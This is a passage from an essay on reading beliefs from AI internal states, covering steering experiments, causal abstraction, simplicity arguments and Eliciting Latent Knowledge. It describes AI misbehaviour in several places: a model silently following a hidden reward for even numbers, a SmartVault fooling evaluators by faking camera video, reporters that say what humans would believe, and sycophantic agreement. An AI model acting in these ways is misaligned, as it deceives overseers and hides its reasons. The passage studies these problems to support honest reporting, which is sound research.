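Here ‖*h*‖ is the length of *h*, and α sets the strength of the change. If *h* = (3, 4) and Δ = (0.3, −0.4), their lengths are 5 and 0.5, so Δ/‖Δ‖ = (0.6, −0.8). With α = 0.5, the researchers would add 0.5 × 5 × (0.6, −0.8) = (1.5, −2) to *h* and get (4.5, 2). This is a large change, because the added vector is half as long as *h*.

In one experiment, Opus 4.6 completed a rhyming couplet about someone who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". It normally ended the second line with "rabbit". The NLA's description of the state at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, and applied the resulting direction only at the line break.

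At strengths of 0.5 and above, "rabbit" disappeared from the endings, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common. But the steering worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". In a stricter test, the researchers replaced the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description. This had no effect on Opus 4.6's rhymes, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, where they used the layer at which earlier work had located the planning.

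The obvious alternative to "the model plans to end on 'rabbit'" is that the state only makes certain words more likely. The edited description contained "mouse" and "house", so the direction might have promoted those words wherever they could fit. Completions that mention the mouse in an awkward place are roughly what we would expect if it did.

The researchers' other experiment avoids this problem. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt (the developer's instructions) contained a formula that rewarded even numbers. The model always gave an odd number when the formula was absent, but when it was present, the model almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The NLA's descriptions indicated that the model had registered the reward for even numbers.

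The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of the state at the end of the formula. They averaged the directions from five descriptions, added the average at that position only, and repeated this ten times with new descriptions. The model gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random direction, and it always answered with a number. The edit only replaced talk of reward with talk of penalty, so it can't have worked by promoting a word that the model then repeated.

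Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the description captures the model's "latent belief about the situation", which comes before its choice of number. Šekrst and Geld argue that the experiment shows only that the state is causally connected to the choice. The state could be a belief, a representation of the task instructions, or a disposition towards a particular output. In each case, steering would shift the model's answers in the same direction.

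The weaker reading is safer, partly because the user asked for an odd number. Anything that stopped the model from tracking the reward might make it follow the user's request again, whether or not it now represented even numbers as penalized. One could test this by asking for any whole number. If the model represented even numbers as penalized, it should favour odd ones, but if it had only stopped tracking the reward, it should behave as it does without the formula.

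One could also ask the model whether 42 or 43 would lose points. After the edit, a model that believes even numbers are penalized should answer "42", while one merely disposed to produce odd numbers should answer "43". It is harder to distinguish the belief from a representation of the instructions, since both lead to "42". Distinguishing them might require a case in which the model has reason to think the instructions are false.

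The result is also fragile. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that small prompt changes altered how often the model chose even numbers, and that the behaviour apparently did not replicate on Anthropic's public interface.

### Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

The Dallas and reward experiments each test one state in one setting. Testing a more complete account of a computation requires many interventions and a way to score them. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) provide a general theory of such tests. They observe that people in one sense already know every causal fact about a network, because they can calculate each number in it from earlier ones, but they lack a simpler account in terms they understand. Similarly, a forecaster wants to describe the weather without tracking every molecule.

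In the theory of causal abstraction, the simpler account of a network is an algorithm, a set of variables that each depend on earlier ones. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if researchers can match its variables to parts of the network's states so that changing a variable has the same effect as changing the matching part. The function that matches them is called the alignment map.

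An interchange intervention sets a variable to the value it would have had on another input. The researcher runs the network on a base input and on a source input, copies the part of the state matched to the variable from the source run into the base run, and lets the network finish. The researcher then makes the same swap in the algorithm. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

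In a small example, the input is four items, and the task is to say whether the first pair and the second pair are alike, meaning that both contain equal items or both contain unequal items. One algorithm computes *L*, which is 1 if the first two items are equal and −1 if not, computes *R* the same way for the last two, and answers "yes" if *L* = *R*.

Suppose one layer of a network holds two numbers, *u* = *L* + *R* and *v* = *L* − *R*, and the rest of the network outputs "yes" when *u* is further from zero than *v*. Neither number alone determines *L*, but a simple alignment map recovers *L* as (*u* + *v*)/2 and *R* as (*u* − *v*)/2.

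| Run | *L* | *R* | Activation (*u*, *v*) | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base input: a, a, b, c | 1 | −1 | (0, 2) | no |
| Source input: d, e, f, f | −1 | 1 | (0, −2) | no |
| Base input with *L* from the source | −1 | −1 | (−2, 0) | yes |

To make the swap, the researcher converts both activations to (*L*, *R*), copies *L* from the source to the other, and converts the result back, which gives (−2, 0). The network then answers "yes", as the algorithm does. Both inputs produced "no" on their own, so the swap can't have worked by copying the source's answer. Copying *u* or *v* without the map would have left the answer at "no". If 930 of 1,000 such swaps gave the algorithm's answer, the accuracy would be 93%. Guessing would score about 50% if the right answers were evenly split between "yes" and "no".

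A high score supports the reading "this part of the state carries the proposition that the first two items are equal" across many combinations of inputs. It doesn't show whether the proposition is believed or merely supposed, because a variable in an algorithm has only a value. The score also depends on the alignment map, which researchers usually have to find by training. In the standard method, distributed alignment search, they adjust the map until swaps in the network give the algorithm's answers, then measure how often new swaps do the same.

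### Putnam's rock and Chalmers's reply

Philosophers had already argued about what it takes for a physical system to run an algorithm. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, an abstract machine with a limited number of states and rules for moving between them. The usual example is a rock, which by his argument implements every such machine.

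Suppose an automaton alternates between two states, A and B. Over four minutes, a rock passes through four physical states, *r*₁ to *r*₄, which all differ a little because the rock's surroundings keep affecting it. If we define "A" as "*r*₁ or *r*₃" and "B" as "*r*₂ or *r*₄", the rock has gone through A, B, A, B, just like the automaton. With different definitions, we could match the rock to any other sequence.

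Putnam was arguing against functionalism, the view that to have a mind is to have the right functional organisation, which he had helped to found. If a rock implements every automaton, then implementing a particular automaton can't be what gives something a mind.

Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that Putnam's definitions describe only what the rock happened to do. An automaton's rules also cover what it would have done from a different state or with a different input. For example, if the machine had started in B, it would have moved to A. A system implements the automaton only if it would have followed the rules in those cases too. Putnam's definitions don't determine what the rock would have done if someone had warmed it beforehand.

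But Chalmers also found that true conditionals are not enough. A system could have a clock and a dial that stays wherever someone sets it. Each dial position stands for one starting state of an automaton without inputs, and each combination of dial position and time is labelled with the state that the automaton would have reached by then. All the conditionals hold, because a different dial setting would have produced a different sequence, also correctly labelled. Yet the system only counts time and records where it started. For automata with inputs, a memory that records every input can play a similar role, as long as the system also gives the right outputs.

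To exclude such cases, Chalmers required the algorithm's state to have several parts, each matching a separate part of the physical system. He also required the physical parts to affect one another as the algorithm's rules specify.

Interchange interventions seem to meet much of Chalmers's demand, because researchers can put a network into combinations of states that no ordinary input would produce and check what follows. But even a perfect interchange score doesn't show that the network uses the proposed algorithm if the alignment map can be any function.

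### Any algorithm fits any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the alignment map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with every network that meets these conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts, which are finite strings of tokens.
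- Different inputs produce different states at every layer. Sutter and colleagues prove that this is almost certain for a transformer, the usual type of language model, when its weights are random real numbers.
- At every layer, for every possible output, some state would lead the network to produce it.
- The network is large enough to give each variable in the algorithm its own place, in the right order, with at least one place left over in each layer.
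- The network solves the task.

The theorem covers swaps in which the copied values come from actual inputs, possibly after earlier swaps. Researchers usually make swaps of this kind.

The proof constructs a suitable map, which recodes a layer's state so that each new number alone identifies the input. For example, if the layer holds three numbers and every input has an identification number, the recoded state might be (17, 17, 17) for input 17 and (42, 42, 42) for input 42, although the real construction uses a different code for each position. Such a code always exists because the inputs are countable, so there are more real numbers than inputs. The input determines every variable in the algorithm, so whichever variable the researcher assigns to a new number can be calculated from that number.

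Without a swap, the map converts (17, 17, 17) back to the network's original state, and the network gives the correct answer because it solves the task. Copying the first number from input 42 into the run on input 17 gives (42, 17, 17), which no single input produces. The map must convert this mixture into some state of the network, but nothing yet determines which one.

The proof uses that freedom. One can work out from (42, 17, 17) which inputs took part in the swap, and so what the algorithm would output. If the algorithm would output "yes", the map sends the mixture to an unused state from which the network outputs "yes". The third condition guarantees that such states exist, and there are uncountably many of them because a small enough change to a state doesn't alter the network's top output. There are only countably many mixtures, so each can get a different state, which keeps the map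 reversible. Repeating this at each layer gives an accuracy of 100%.

The score is perfect because the map already contains the answers. It assigns mixtures to network states after the algorithm's requirements have been worked out, just as Putnam assigned physical states to "A" and "B" after seeing what the rock did. The recoded numbers also resemble Chalmers's input memory, because each one records the whole input. The three numbers meet Chalmers's requirement for separate parts, even though each may depend on every neuron in the layer.

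### Networks that have learned nothing

Even if a proof shows that a map exists, it may be impossible to find in practice, so Sutter and colleagues trained some maps. They began with a three-layer network that solved the task about pairs more than 99% of the time. With non-linear maps, accuracy for the algorithm with *L* and *R* was close to perfect in every layer. With linear maps, it fell substantially in the third layer, from which a researcher might have concluded that the two variables are easier to find early in the network. The most complex map also scored above 80% on a network with random weights.

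The other task was closer to ordinary language. The model had to complete sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second of the two people named. If the giver is the second, the algorithm outputs the first name, and otherwise it outputs the second. Swapping in the variable's value from a sentence in which the first person gives something should therefore change the answer from "Juana" to "Kristi".

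Sutter and colleagues tried this on four Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two larger models had learned the task by the end of training. Yet with a non-linear map, the algorithm aligned perfectly with randomly initialised versions of all four. For the largest model, a map with eight layers scored close to 100% at every stage of training, although the model only began to do the task at about step 3,000.

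The theorem doesn't cover these random networks, because they don't solve the task, so the experiments go further than the proof. The likely explanation is that the map, itself a neural network trained on a million swaps, solved the task. The random network only had to keep different sentences distinguishable and respond to the states that the map returned.

For the pairs task, even the non-linear maps scored only about 50% on an algorithm that simply copies the first item into a variable. When the researchers reduced the training set from 1.28 million swaps to 1,000, the map reached 99% on those same swaps. This suggests that a suitable map exists but was too complicated for the network they used as a map. When they repeated the names experiment on five further versions of the largest model, alignment failed completely for one version, perhaps because the map was badly trained.

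In the main experiment, the test sentences were new but reused names from training. The most useful failure came when Sutter and colleagues tested with entirely different names. They could no longer find an alignment for the random network, even with a complex map. For the trained network, the non-linear map still scored perfectly and the linear map did reasonably well. Apparently, the random network's map had learned something about particular names, while the trained network's map had captured something more general.

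### The dilemma about alignment maps

The theorem doesn't apply if the map has to be linear. A linear map can rotate or stretch a layer's states, but it can't map each mixture independently of the others. In the experiments on the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps also rose roughly in step with the model's own ability and came close to 100% only at the end of training. A high score with a linear map is therefore much better evidence that the network uses the variable than a high score with an unrestricted map.

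Even so, the linear map sometimes scored higher than the network did on the task itself, so it may also have learned part of the task. Sutter and colleagues mention another problem that Makelov and colleagues raised in 2024. Swapping one part of a state may change the output by activating a parallel pathway that the network wasn't using for that variable. Others replied that such misleading results may come from how researchers evaluate the swap and what they count as a cause.

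The larger difficulty is that networks may not store everything linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. In a network trained on Othello, a non-linear probe easily found the black and white discs, which were hard to find with a linear probe. A researcher who allows only linear maps could miss a variable that the network uses and reject a correct reading.

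Sutter and colleagues therefore describe a dilemma. If researchers insist on linear maps, their results depend on an assumption about how networks store information, which is one of the things they hoped to discover. If they allow any map, every algorithm passes the test. They can choose a compromise between these extremes, but the theory of causal abstraction provides no principled way to weigh accuracy against complexity. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case, and using linear maps where there is reason to think the features are linear. They find it intuitive that the linear map's close match with training is evidence for linear storage, but say they cannot justify this formally.

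The Dallas and NLA experiments are less exposed to the theorem than these scores might suggest. The map in the proof succeeds because it is designed using the desired outputs. In the Dallas experiment, the researchers trained the substitute network to imitate the model and did not adjust it to produce "Sacramento". The NLA's reconstructor is highly non-linear, but its training rewarded it for rebuilding activations, not for making edits work. A correct prediction about a swap is stronger evidence when the map was trained for another purpose, because the prediction could have failed.

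A map trained on swaps needs other safeguards. Researchers can test it on names, topics and wordings that were not in its training data. As with probes, they can also compare its scores on the trained network and on a randomised copy. Even if the score on the randomised copy is much worse, a different algorithm might align with the trained network just as well.

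## Preferring the simpler reading

When two readings do equally well on every test, most people choose the simpler one. In the stories about the room, they would read the state as "the key is in the chest" rather than "the key is in the chest, and the door is locked or the lamp is lit", even before seeing the one situation that distinguishes the two. Without some preference like this, the list of candidates would still be long after any realistic number of observations. But it isn't always clear which reading is simpler, or why the simpler one should be right.

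### What is supposed to be simple

Someone who calls a reading simple might mean that its proposition takes few words to state. They might instead mean that the alignment map from the numbers to the proposition takes little information to specify. Or they might mean that the reading belongs to an account of the whole system that explains its behaviour with few attitudes and few exceptions.

These can disagree. In Othello, "black" is at least as simple a proposition as "mine", but only "mine" has a linear map.

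Choosing the simplest proposition for a state can also complicate the account of the whole model. Suppose the model is continuing a detective novel, and one of its states goes with the sentence "the butler is innocent". The shortest reading is that the model believes this. But the model also writes that the inspector finds the butler's fingerprints, and it answers "the butler" when asked who did it. If we attribute this belief to the model, we have to treat both outputs as exceptions. "The narrator believes that the butler is innocent" is a longer proposition, but it requires no exceptions.

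A simple map can also lengthen the account of what the network computes. Suppose a network stores the day of the week as a point on a circle and adds days by turning the point. A researcher could use seven linear maps, one to detect each day, with yes or no as the output. Explaining how the network adds days then takes a table of 7 × 7 = 49 entries, such as "Monday plus two is Wednesday". A map that reads the angle is non-linear, but it shortens the account to one rule, which is to turn the point by a seventh of a circle for each day added.

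The simplicity of the whole account arguably matters most, because people want readings in order to explain what a system does. But nobody can write out such an account for a large language model, so researchers measure the simplicity of the map instead.

### Description length

A simple map that makes many mistakes may be worse than a complicated one that makes few. Description length measures both a map's complexity and its errors in bits.

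Imagine that Alice and Bob both have a network's activations, but only Alice has the correct label for each one. She wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. She can send him a map that predicts the labels, followed by whatever he needs to correct its errors. If the map gives the right label *y* a probability of *p*(*y*), the correction for that case costs −log₂ *p*(*y*) bits. The description length is the total:

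bits for the map + the sum of −log₂ *p*(*y*) over all cases

Suppose that the labels are "yes" and "no", and that a map taking 500 bits to write down is wrong in 1% of cases. Each right prediction costs −log₂ 0.99 = 0.0145 bits, and each wrong one costs −log₂ 0.01 = 6.64 bits. In 10,000 cases, the 9,900 right predictions cost about 144 bits and the 100 wrong ones about 664, so the errors cost 808 bits and the total is 1,308. A rival map takes 2,000 bits but is wrong in only 0.1% of cases:

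| Map | Cases | Bits for the map | Bits for its errors | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple, 1% errors | 10,000 | 500 | 808 | 1,308 |
| Complicated, 0.1% errors | 10,000 | 2,000 | 114 | 2,114 |
| Simple, 1% errors | 100,000 | 500 | 8,080 | 8,580 |
| Complicated, 0.1% errors | 100,000 | 2,000 | 1,140 | 3,140 |

The simple map is the better choice up to about 21,600 cases, and the complicated one is better beyond that. This seems right, because a complicated map might fit a small sample by luck, but a lasting difference in accuracy justifies the extra complexity. If two maps make exactly the same predictions, however, they make the same errors no matter how many cases there are, so the only basis for choosing between them is their length.

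Voita and Titov (2020) brought the idea into work on probes in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label each word as a noun, verb and so on. For comparison, they used a control task in which every word in the vocabulary had a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Nothing in ELMo's training would lead it to represent these tags, so a probe could only memorize them.

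| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random tags | Description length, real labels | Description length, random tags |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163,000 bits | 267,000 bits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85,000 bits | 470,000 bits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103,000 bits | 612,000 bits |

At layer 0, which represents each word without its context, accuracy was higher for the random tags than for the real labels. Accuracy alone would suggest that the layer represents random tags better than grammar. Description length was shorter for the real labels, because memorizing the random tags took a much bigger probe. Voita and Titov used a training method that removes neurons a probe doesn't need. It shrank the probe's two hidden layers from 1,000 neurons each to 33 and 49 for the real labels, but only to 214 and 137 for the random tags.

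It is hard to say how many bits a neural network's weights are worth, but a second method works without that number. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels uncompressed, and she and Bob both train the same probe on them. She uses that probe to compress the next portion, they retrain on everything sent so far, and they continue until Bob has all the labels. If a probe can learn the labels from a few examples, the later portions compress well and the total number of bits is small. The two methods gave similar results.

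Like high accuracy, a short description doesn't show that the network uses the information.

### The case for linear maps

Most researchers favor simple maps by using only linear ones, rather than by calculating description lengths. This is a rough substitute, because a linear map isn't always short. For a layer with 2,880 numbers, a linear map to a single yes or no has 2,880 coefficients and a constant, which at 16 bits each come to about 46,000 bits. A non-linear rule such as "this number is further from zero than that one" might take fewer than 100 bits.

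A better reason to favour linear maps is that each layer of a network starts by taking weighted combinations of the numbers it receives, so information stored along a direction is easy for the next layer to use. Some evidence also supports linearity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that linear probes succeed across many models and concepts, that researchers can change a model's behaviour by steering along one direction, and that sparse autoencoders find directions that work for steering. Sutter and colleagues also found that linear maps fitted a language model better as it trained. The review still treats linearity as an approximation that holds in some settings, not as a general law.

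The success of a linear probe is weaker evidence of a linear representation than it looks. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) cites a mathematical result that if a network with random weights has enough outputs, a linear map can recover almost any smooth function of the input from them. The map can be this simple only because the network has already computed so many different functions of the input that some weighted sum of them matches the target.

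A linear probe's failure to find information doesn't prove that the network lacks it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a non-linear probe that recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages. The network encoded this structure in a form that linear probes could not use as well.

Linear maps can also pass an interchange test for the wrong reason. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a thought experiment. A model chooses "is" or "are" depending on whether the subject is singular or plural. It also has a neuron that records the subject's gender, but nothing later in the model uses this neuron.

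For example, let *g* be −3 for a man and 3 for a woman, and let *n* be −1 for a singular subject and 1 for a plural one. The model writes "is" when *n* is negative and "are" when it is positive. A linear map turns these into *s* = *g* + *n* and *d* = *g* − *n*. For "the man", (*g*, *n*) = (−3, −1), so (*s*, *d*) = (−4, −2). For "the woman", (*g*, *n*) = (3, −1), so (*s*, *d*) = (2, 4). Copying *s* from the woman to the man gives (2, −2), and converting back gives *n* = (2 + 2)/2 = 2, so the model now writes "are". The verb changes because the map combines a direction that records gender with one that controls the verb, which makes it look as though the model uses gender to choose the verb.

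Observing the model without interfering would expose this mistake, because it writes "is" after "the woman". That check would fail if the data contained only phrases like "the man" and "the women", where gender and number always vary together. The team also trained linear maps on real models and found such false features in two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

### Grue and quus

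Any measure of simplicity depends on a language for describing things, and changing the language can change the result. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this point in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) with an invented word, "grue". A thing is grue if someone examines it before a chosen future date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. But if all emeralds are grue, those first examined after that date will be blue.

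"Grue" seems more complicated than "green" because its definition mentions a date. Goodman replied by introducing "bleen", which swaps the two colours. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention a date to define "green", which would mean "grue if examined before the date, and otherwise bleen".

"Mine" and "black" in Othello are related in the same way as "green" and "grue", with the player's turn in place of the date. A linear map finds one of them in the network's activations and not the other, which helps to settle which reading to prefer. The network gives no such help in choosing between "the key is in the chest" and "the key is in the chest if this text has fewer than a million tokens, and otherwise it is not" if nobody has tested it on longer texts, because both readings fit the same direction in the activations, through the same map. They differ only in the proposition,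 and the second would be the shorter of the two in a language that had a single word for it.

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke described a similar problem about arithmetic. He defined "quus" so that *x* quus *y* is *x* + *y* if both numbers are less than 57, and 5 otherwise. If someone has never added a number as large as 57, all their past answers fit both plus and quus. Asked for 68 + 57, they answer 125. Kripke asked what makes it true that they meant plus all along, and should not have answered 5.

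A researcher can test a network on 68 + 57, but the same problem then arises with larger numbers. Suppose the network adds correctly up to 40 digits and goes wrong after that. It might be adding with some mistakes, or correctly computing a function that differs from addition after 40 digits. Kripke didn't think simplicity could settle such cases. Simplicity can help someone choose between two hypotheses about a fact, but his imagined sceptic denies that there is any fact about which function the person meant. If the sceptic is right, the simpler reading is more convenient but no more likely to be correct.

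### Natural properties and the choice of language

The philosopher David Lewis offered an answer to both puzzles. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), he argued that some properties are more natural than others, whatever words people have. Green things resemble one another in a way that grue things don't. He also held that naturalness helps determine what thoughts and words are about. The right interpretation is the one that best combines fitting the person's behaviour with assigning natural contents to their thoughts and words. On this view, the person in Kripke's example meant plus, and this is a fact about them, not just a convenient description.

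If Lewis is right, choosing the simpler proposition can lead to the correct reading, provided that the language's short words stand for natural properties. This is harder to apply to a network. Lewis thought that the most natural properties were probably those of fundamental physics, and that other properties were less natural the longer their definitions in those terms. Nobody can write such a definition of "diamond", let alone of "being tested". A network may also sort its inputs in useful ways that people have no words for, in which case human vocabulary would be a poor guide to what is simple for the network.

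A mathematical reply comes from the theory of Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a thing is the length of the shortest program that prints it. This depends on the programming language, but only up to a point. According to the invariance theorem, for any two general-purpose languages *A* and *B* there is a constant *c* such that, for every *x*:

|*K*_A(*x*) − *K*_B(*x*)| ≤ *c*

A programmer can write an interpreter for *B* in language *A*. Putting that interpreter in front of any program in *B* turns it into a program in *A*, so switching from *B* to *A* adds at most the length of the interpreter.

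The constant is the same for every *x*, but it can be large. Suppose that a change of language can make each map in the worked example up to 1,000 bits longer or shorter. With 10,000 cases, the simple map could grow to 1,500 bits and the complicated one shrink to 1,000. The totals would then be 2,308 and 1,114 bits, so the complicated map would win instead. With 100,000 cases, the complicated map would win even if it grew to 3,000 bits and the simple one shrank to nothing, because the totals would be 4,140 and 8,080 bits. Enough data can therefore make the choice of language unimportant, as long as the readings differ in how well they predict that data. Green and grue predict the data equally well until the date arrives, so until then the choice of language can determine which one is preferred.

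### Two reporters

AI safety researchers have studied a case where choosing between two simple readings could have serious consequences. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to train a model to report what it knows when people can't check the answer. Their report describes the Alignment Research Center's approach.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of the SmartVault, an AI system that guards a diamond. Its predictor takes in the video from a camera and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system looks for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. It could get a good video by stopping a thief, or by letting the diamond be stolen and putting a picture of it in front of the camera. To predict the video correctly in the second case, the predictor has to take the picture into account, so its internal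 state should contain the information that something is wrong.

The developers therefore train a reporter, which takes the predictor's internal state and a question, such as "Is the diamond in the room?", and gives an answer. In effect, a reporter is an alignment map whose output is in words. The developers can train it only on cases where they are sure of the answer, and at least two reporters would get all of those right. One, the direct translator, finds the part of the predictor's state that represents the diamond's location and puts it into words. Another, the human simulator, takes the actions and the predicted video and works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

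| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The diamond is safe, and people can tell | yes | yes |
| Someone has stolen it, and people can tell | no | no |
| Someone has stolen it, and nobody could tell | no | yes |

The two reporters differ only in the third row, and the developers can't label cases of that kind. If the developers mislabel cases in the other rows, the human simulator will even do better in training than the other reporter, because it reproduces their mistakes.

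Christiano and colleagues first looked for better data. One person could operate the vault and try to fool the others, then label what really happened. That would defeat a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer, but not one that imitates an observer who thinks of every trick a person could invent. Such a reporter would fail only when the system used a trick beyond human understanding, such as one that relies on unknown facts about transistors. AI assistants could teach people more science, but training a network may be a more efficient way to get knowledge than doing science that people can follow. People could also try to adopt the best available model of the world as their own, but that model might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond".

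They concluded that data alone would not be enough, and tried to find a penalty that would make training prefer the direct translator.

### Penalties and counterexamples

The obvious penalty is on complexity. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people understand the world, while the direct translator only needs a kind of dictionary from the predictor's variables to human concepts. The length of that dictionary depends on how the predictor represents things. A predictor that tracks solid objects might need only a short entry for "diamond", but one that tracks atoms needs a much longer entry specifying which arrangements of atoms are diamonds. Other predictors could represent things in even stranger ways. The human simulator stays the same size whichever predictor is used. If it takes a million bits, the direct translator is simpler when the dictionary takes 200,000 bits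 but not when it takes five million.

Christiano and colleagues also considered a penalty on computation time. To answer each question, the human simulator has to work through what a person would infer from the video, while the direct translator can look up a result that the predictor has already computed. This advantage could last as predictors get bigger, because the translator reuses more work. But if a predictor has 10 trillion variables, the translator may have to combine a great many of them to find the answer, while the inferences people would make about the training videos may be fairly easy, so the human simulator could be faster. Asking very hard questions wouldn't necessarily help, because both reporters could fail to answer a question that depends on breaking a code, for instance. Christiano and colleagues found this counterexample less convincing than the others and left open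 whether a cleverly chosen set of questions could make the direct translator faster.

Another idea was to penalize reporters that depend on things the predictor computes late, because the human simulator needs the predicted video, which comes last. But a robber might first rig the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and only later decide whether to steal it. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, even though the robber may still take it. A reporter that answers "yes" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so can therefore finish early, and its answer will be wrong if the robber goes ahead.

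The remaining penalties are meant to exploit other differences between the two reporters. The human simulator works with any predictor that produces a video, while a dictionary works with only one, so developers could penalize reporters that work with many predictors. A bad reporter could avoid this penalty by checking that it has the expected predictor and giving nonsense otherwise. Developers could also look for inconsistencies, such as a reporter that describes tampering when it is visible but not in an almost identical case where it is hidden. A bad reporter might then learn to keep its stories consistent, which might still take less computation than translating. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" treats this last argument as far from watertight.

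Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that would work however training shaped the network, so they rejected a proposal if they could conceive of one way for it to fail. Their counterexamples show that the simpler map can be the wrong one, and that this becomes more likely as the network's way of representing the world moves away from ours. They don't show that a penalty on complexity would fail in a typical network. Christiano put the chance that a method meeting the group's standard exists at about 50%.

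### Evidence from training

Results from real models are more encouraging, though they come from easier cases. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* used models trained to make systematic mistakes whenever "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes, especially on the middle layers, usually recovered the right answer even when the model gave the wrong one. But the researchers already had the right answers, and the models had learned to make the mistakes only in a last round of training. The result might not hold for a model that has learned things no person knows.

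Some developers hope that simplicity will solve the problem without any special penalty. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) describe this idea in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*. If human feedback is nearly right, the simplest behaviour that fits it might be the intended behaviour, without the human errors. Some evidence supports this. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions first, and strong models trained on a weaker model's labels avoid some of its errors. However, some errors are simple too. For example, "agree with the user" is a short rule that earns a lot of reward from people who like agreement.

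Harris and colleagues tried telling the model how reliable its evaluator was. They asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to judge whether a user's answers to one-digit additions were correct. The training reward for accepting wrong answers varied, and a label in the prompt stated how easily the evaluator could be swayed. They then tested the model with a label it had never seen, for an evaluator who could not be swayed. With this label, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels and 47.6% for one trained with labels in random order.

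Results varied widely around the average. Six of the nine runs learned to follow the label, and three kept agreeing with the user. The runs differed only in their random seed, so the same data and training method led to different ways of generalizing. A developer who relies on training to find the intended rule would need a way to tell which rule a given run had learned.

### The impossibility theorem

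*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turns this worry into a theorem. The paper represents the world and the AI system's picture of it as variables that cause one another. It defines an honest answer as the value to which the system itself assigns the highest probability. Its counterpart to the human simulator is the evaluation simulator, which gives whatever answer the evaluator would think correct.

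The theorem has three main conditions:

- Training rewards the answers that match the evaluator's best guess.
- The evaluator never makes a mistake in the training situations, but would make one in some other situation.
- Training is indifferent between systems that perform perfectly in the training situations. In other words, as far as the developers know, it could produce any of them.

Under these conditions, training may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest system.

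A system trained to judge whether computer code is correct, with a human engineer as the evaluator, could have the goal of giving the true answer or of giving the engineer's answer. In training the engineer is always right, so the same behaviour is best for both goals. Outside training, some code has a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice, and there the two goals require different answers. A system that always aims to give the engineer's answer still performs perfectly in training. Since training does not favour one perfect performer over another, it may produce that system.

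If the engineer makes mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict, the honest answer sometimes loses reward. Friedl and colleagues prove that, as a result, every system that performs perfectly is an evaluation simulator.

Three other assumptions help the developers: the system and the developers divide the world into the same variables, each question refers clearly to one of those variables, and the system is never wrong about what it observes. Without the first, the diamond might not correspond to anything in the system's picture of the world, and it would be unclear what an honest answer was.

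The theorem is weaker than the title suggests. It depends mostly on the condition of indifference, which comes close to assuming that nothing in training favours honesty. It also shows only that training *may* produce the simulator. It gives no probability, so a method that produced an honest system 99% of the time would be consistent with it.

The theorem therefore doesn't rule out the penalties that Christiano and colleagues considered. A penalty on complexity or computation time makes training favour some perfect performers over others. Ordinary training probably does this too, given how readily networks learn simple functions. These biases help only if they favour the honest system, and the theorem doesn't show whether they do.

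Developers could base the feedback on the system's internal states as well as its answers, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods to do this. Training could then distinguish the two systems even if they answer every question the same way. But developers would first need to identify which internal state carries the system's belief about the diamond, without relying on the system's own reports.

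## Checking a reading against the system's other beliefs and goals

Someone who takes an umbrella to work probably believes that it will rain, but this belief explains the action only when combined with a desire to stay dry. A person who expected rain and wanted to get wet would leave the umbrella at home. The action is evidence about the belief and the desire together, so an interpreter who revises their reading of one may have to revise their reading of the other.

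A chatbot's answers can fit more than one combination of beliefs and goals. Suppose that a chatbot names Canberra as the capital of Australia, the user insists that it is Sydney, and the chatbot agrees. It might now believe that the capital is Sydney and want to tell the truth, or it might still believe that the capital is Canberra and want to please the user. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, mention the second kind of explanation as one possible reason why models' answers change so easily with the wording of a prompt.

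The philosopher Robert Stalnaker combined the use principle about desire with a matching account of belief. On his account, to believe *p* is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if *p* and one's other beliefs were true. Desire and belief are each defined partly in terms of the other, so nobody can apply either definition to one state alone.

### Quine's translator and Davidson's charity

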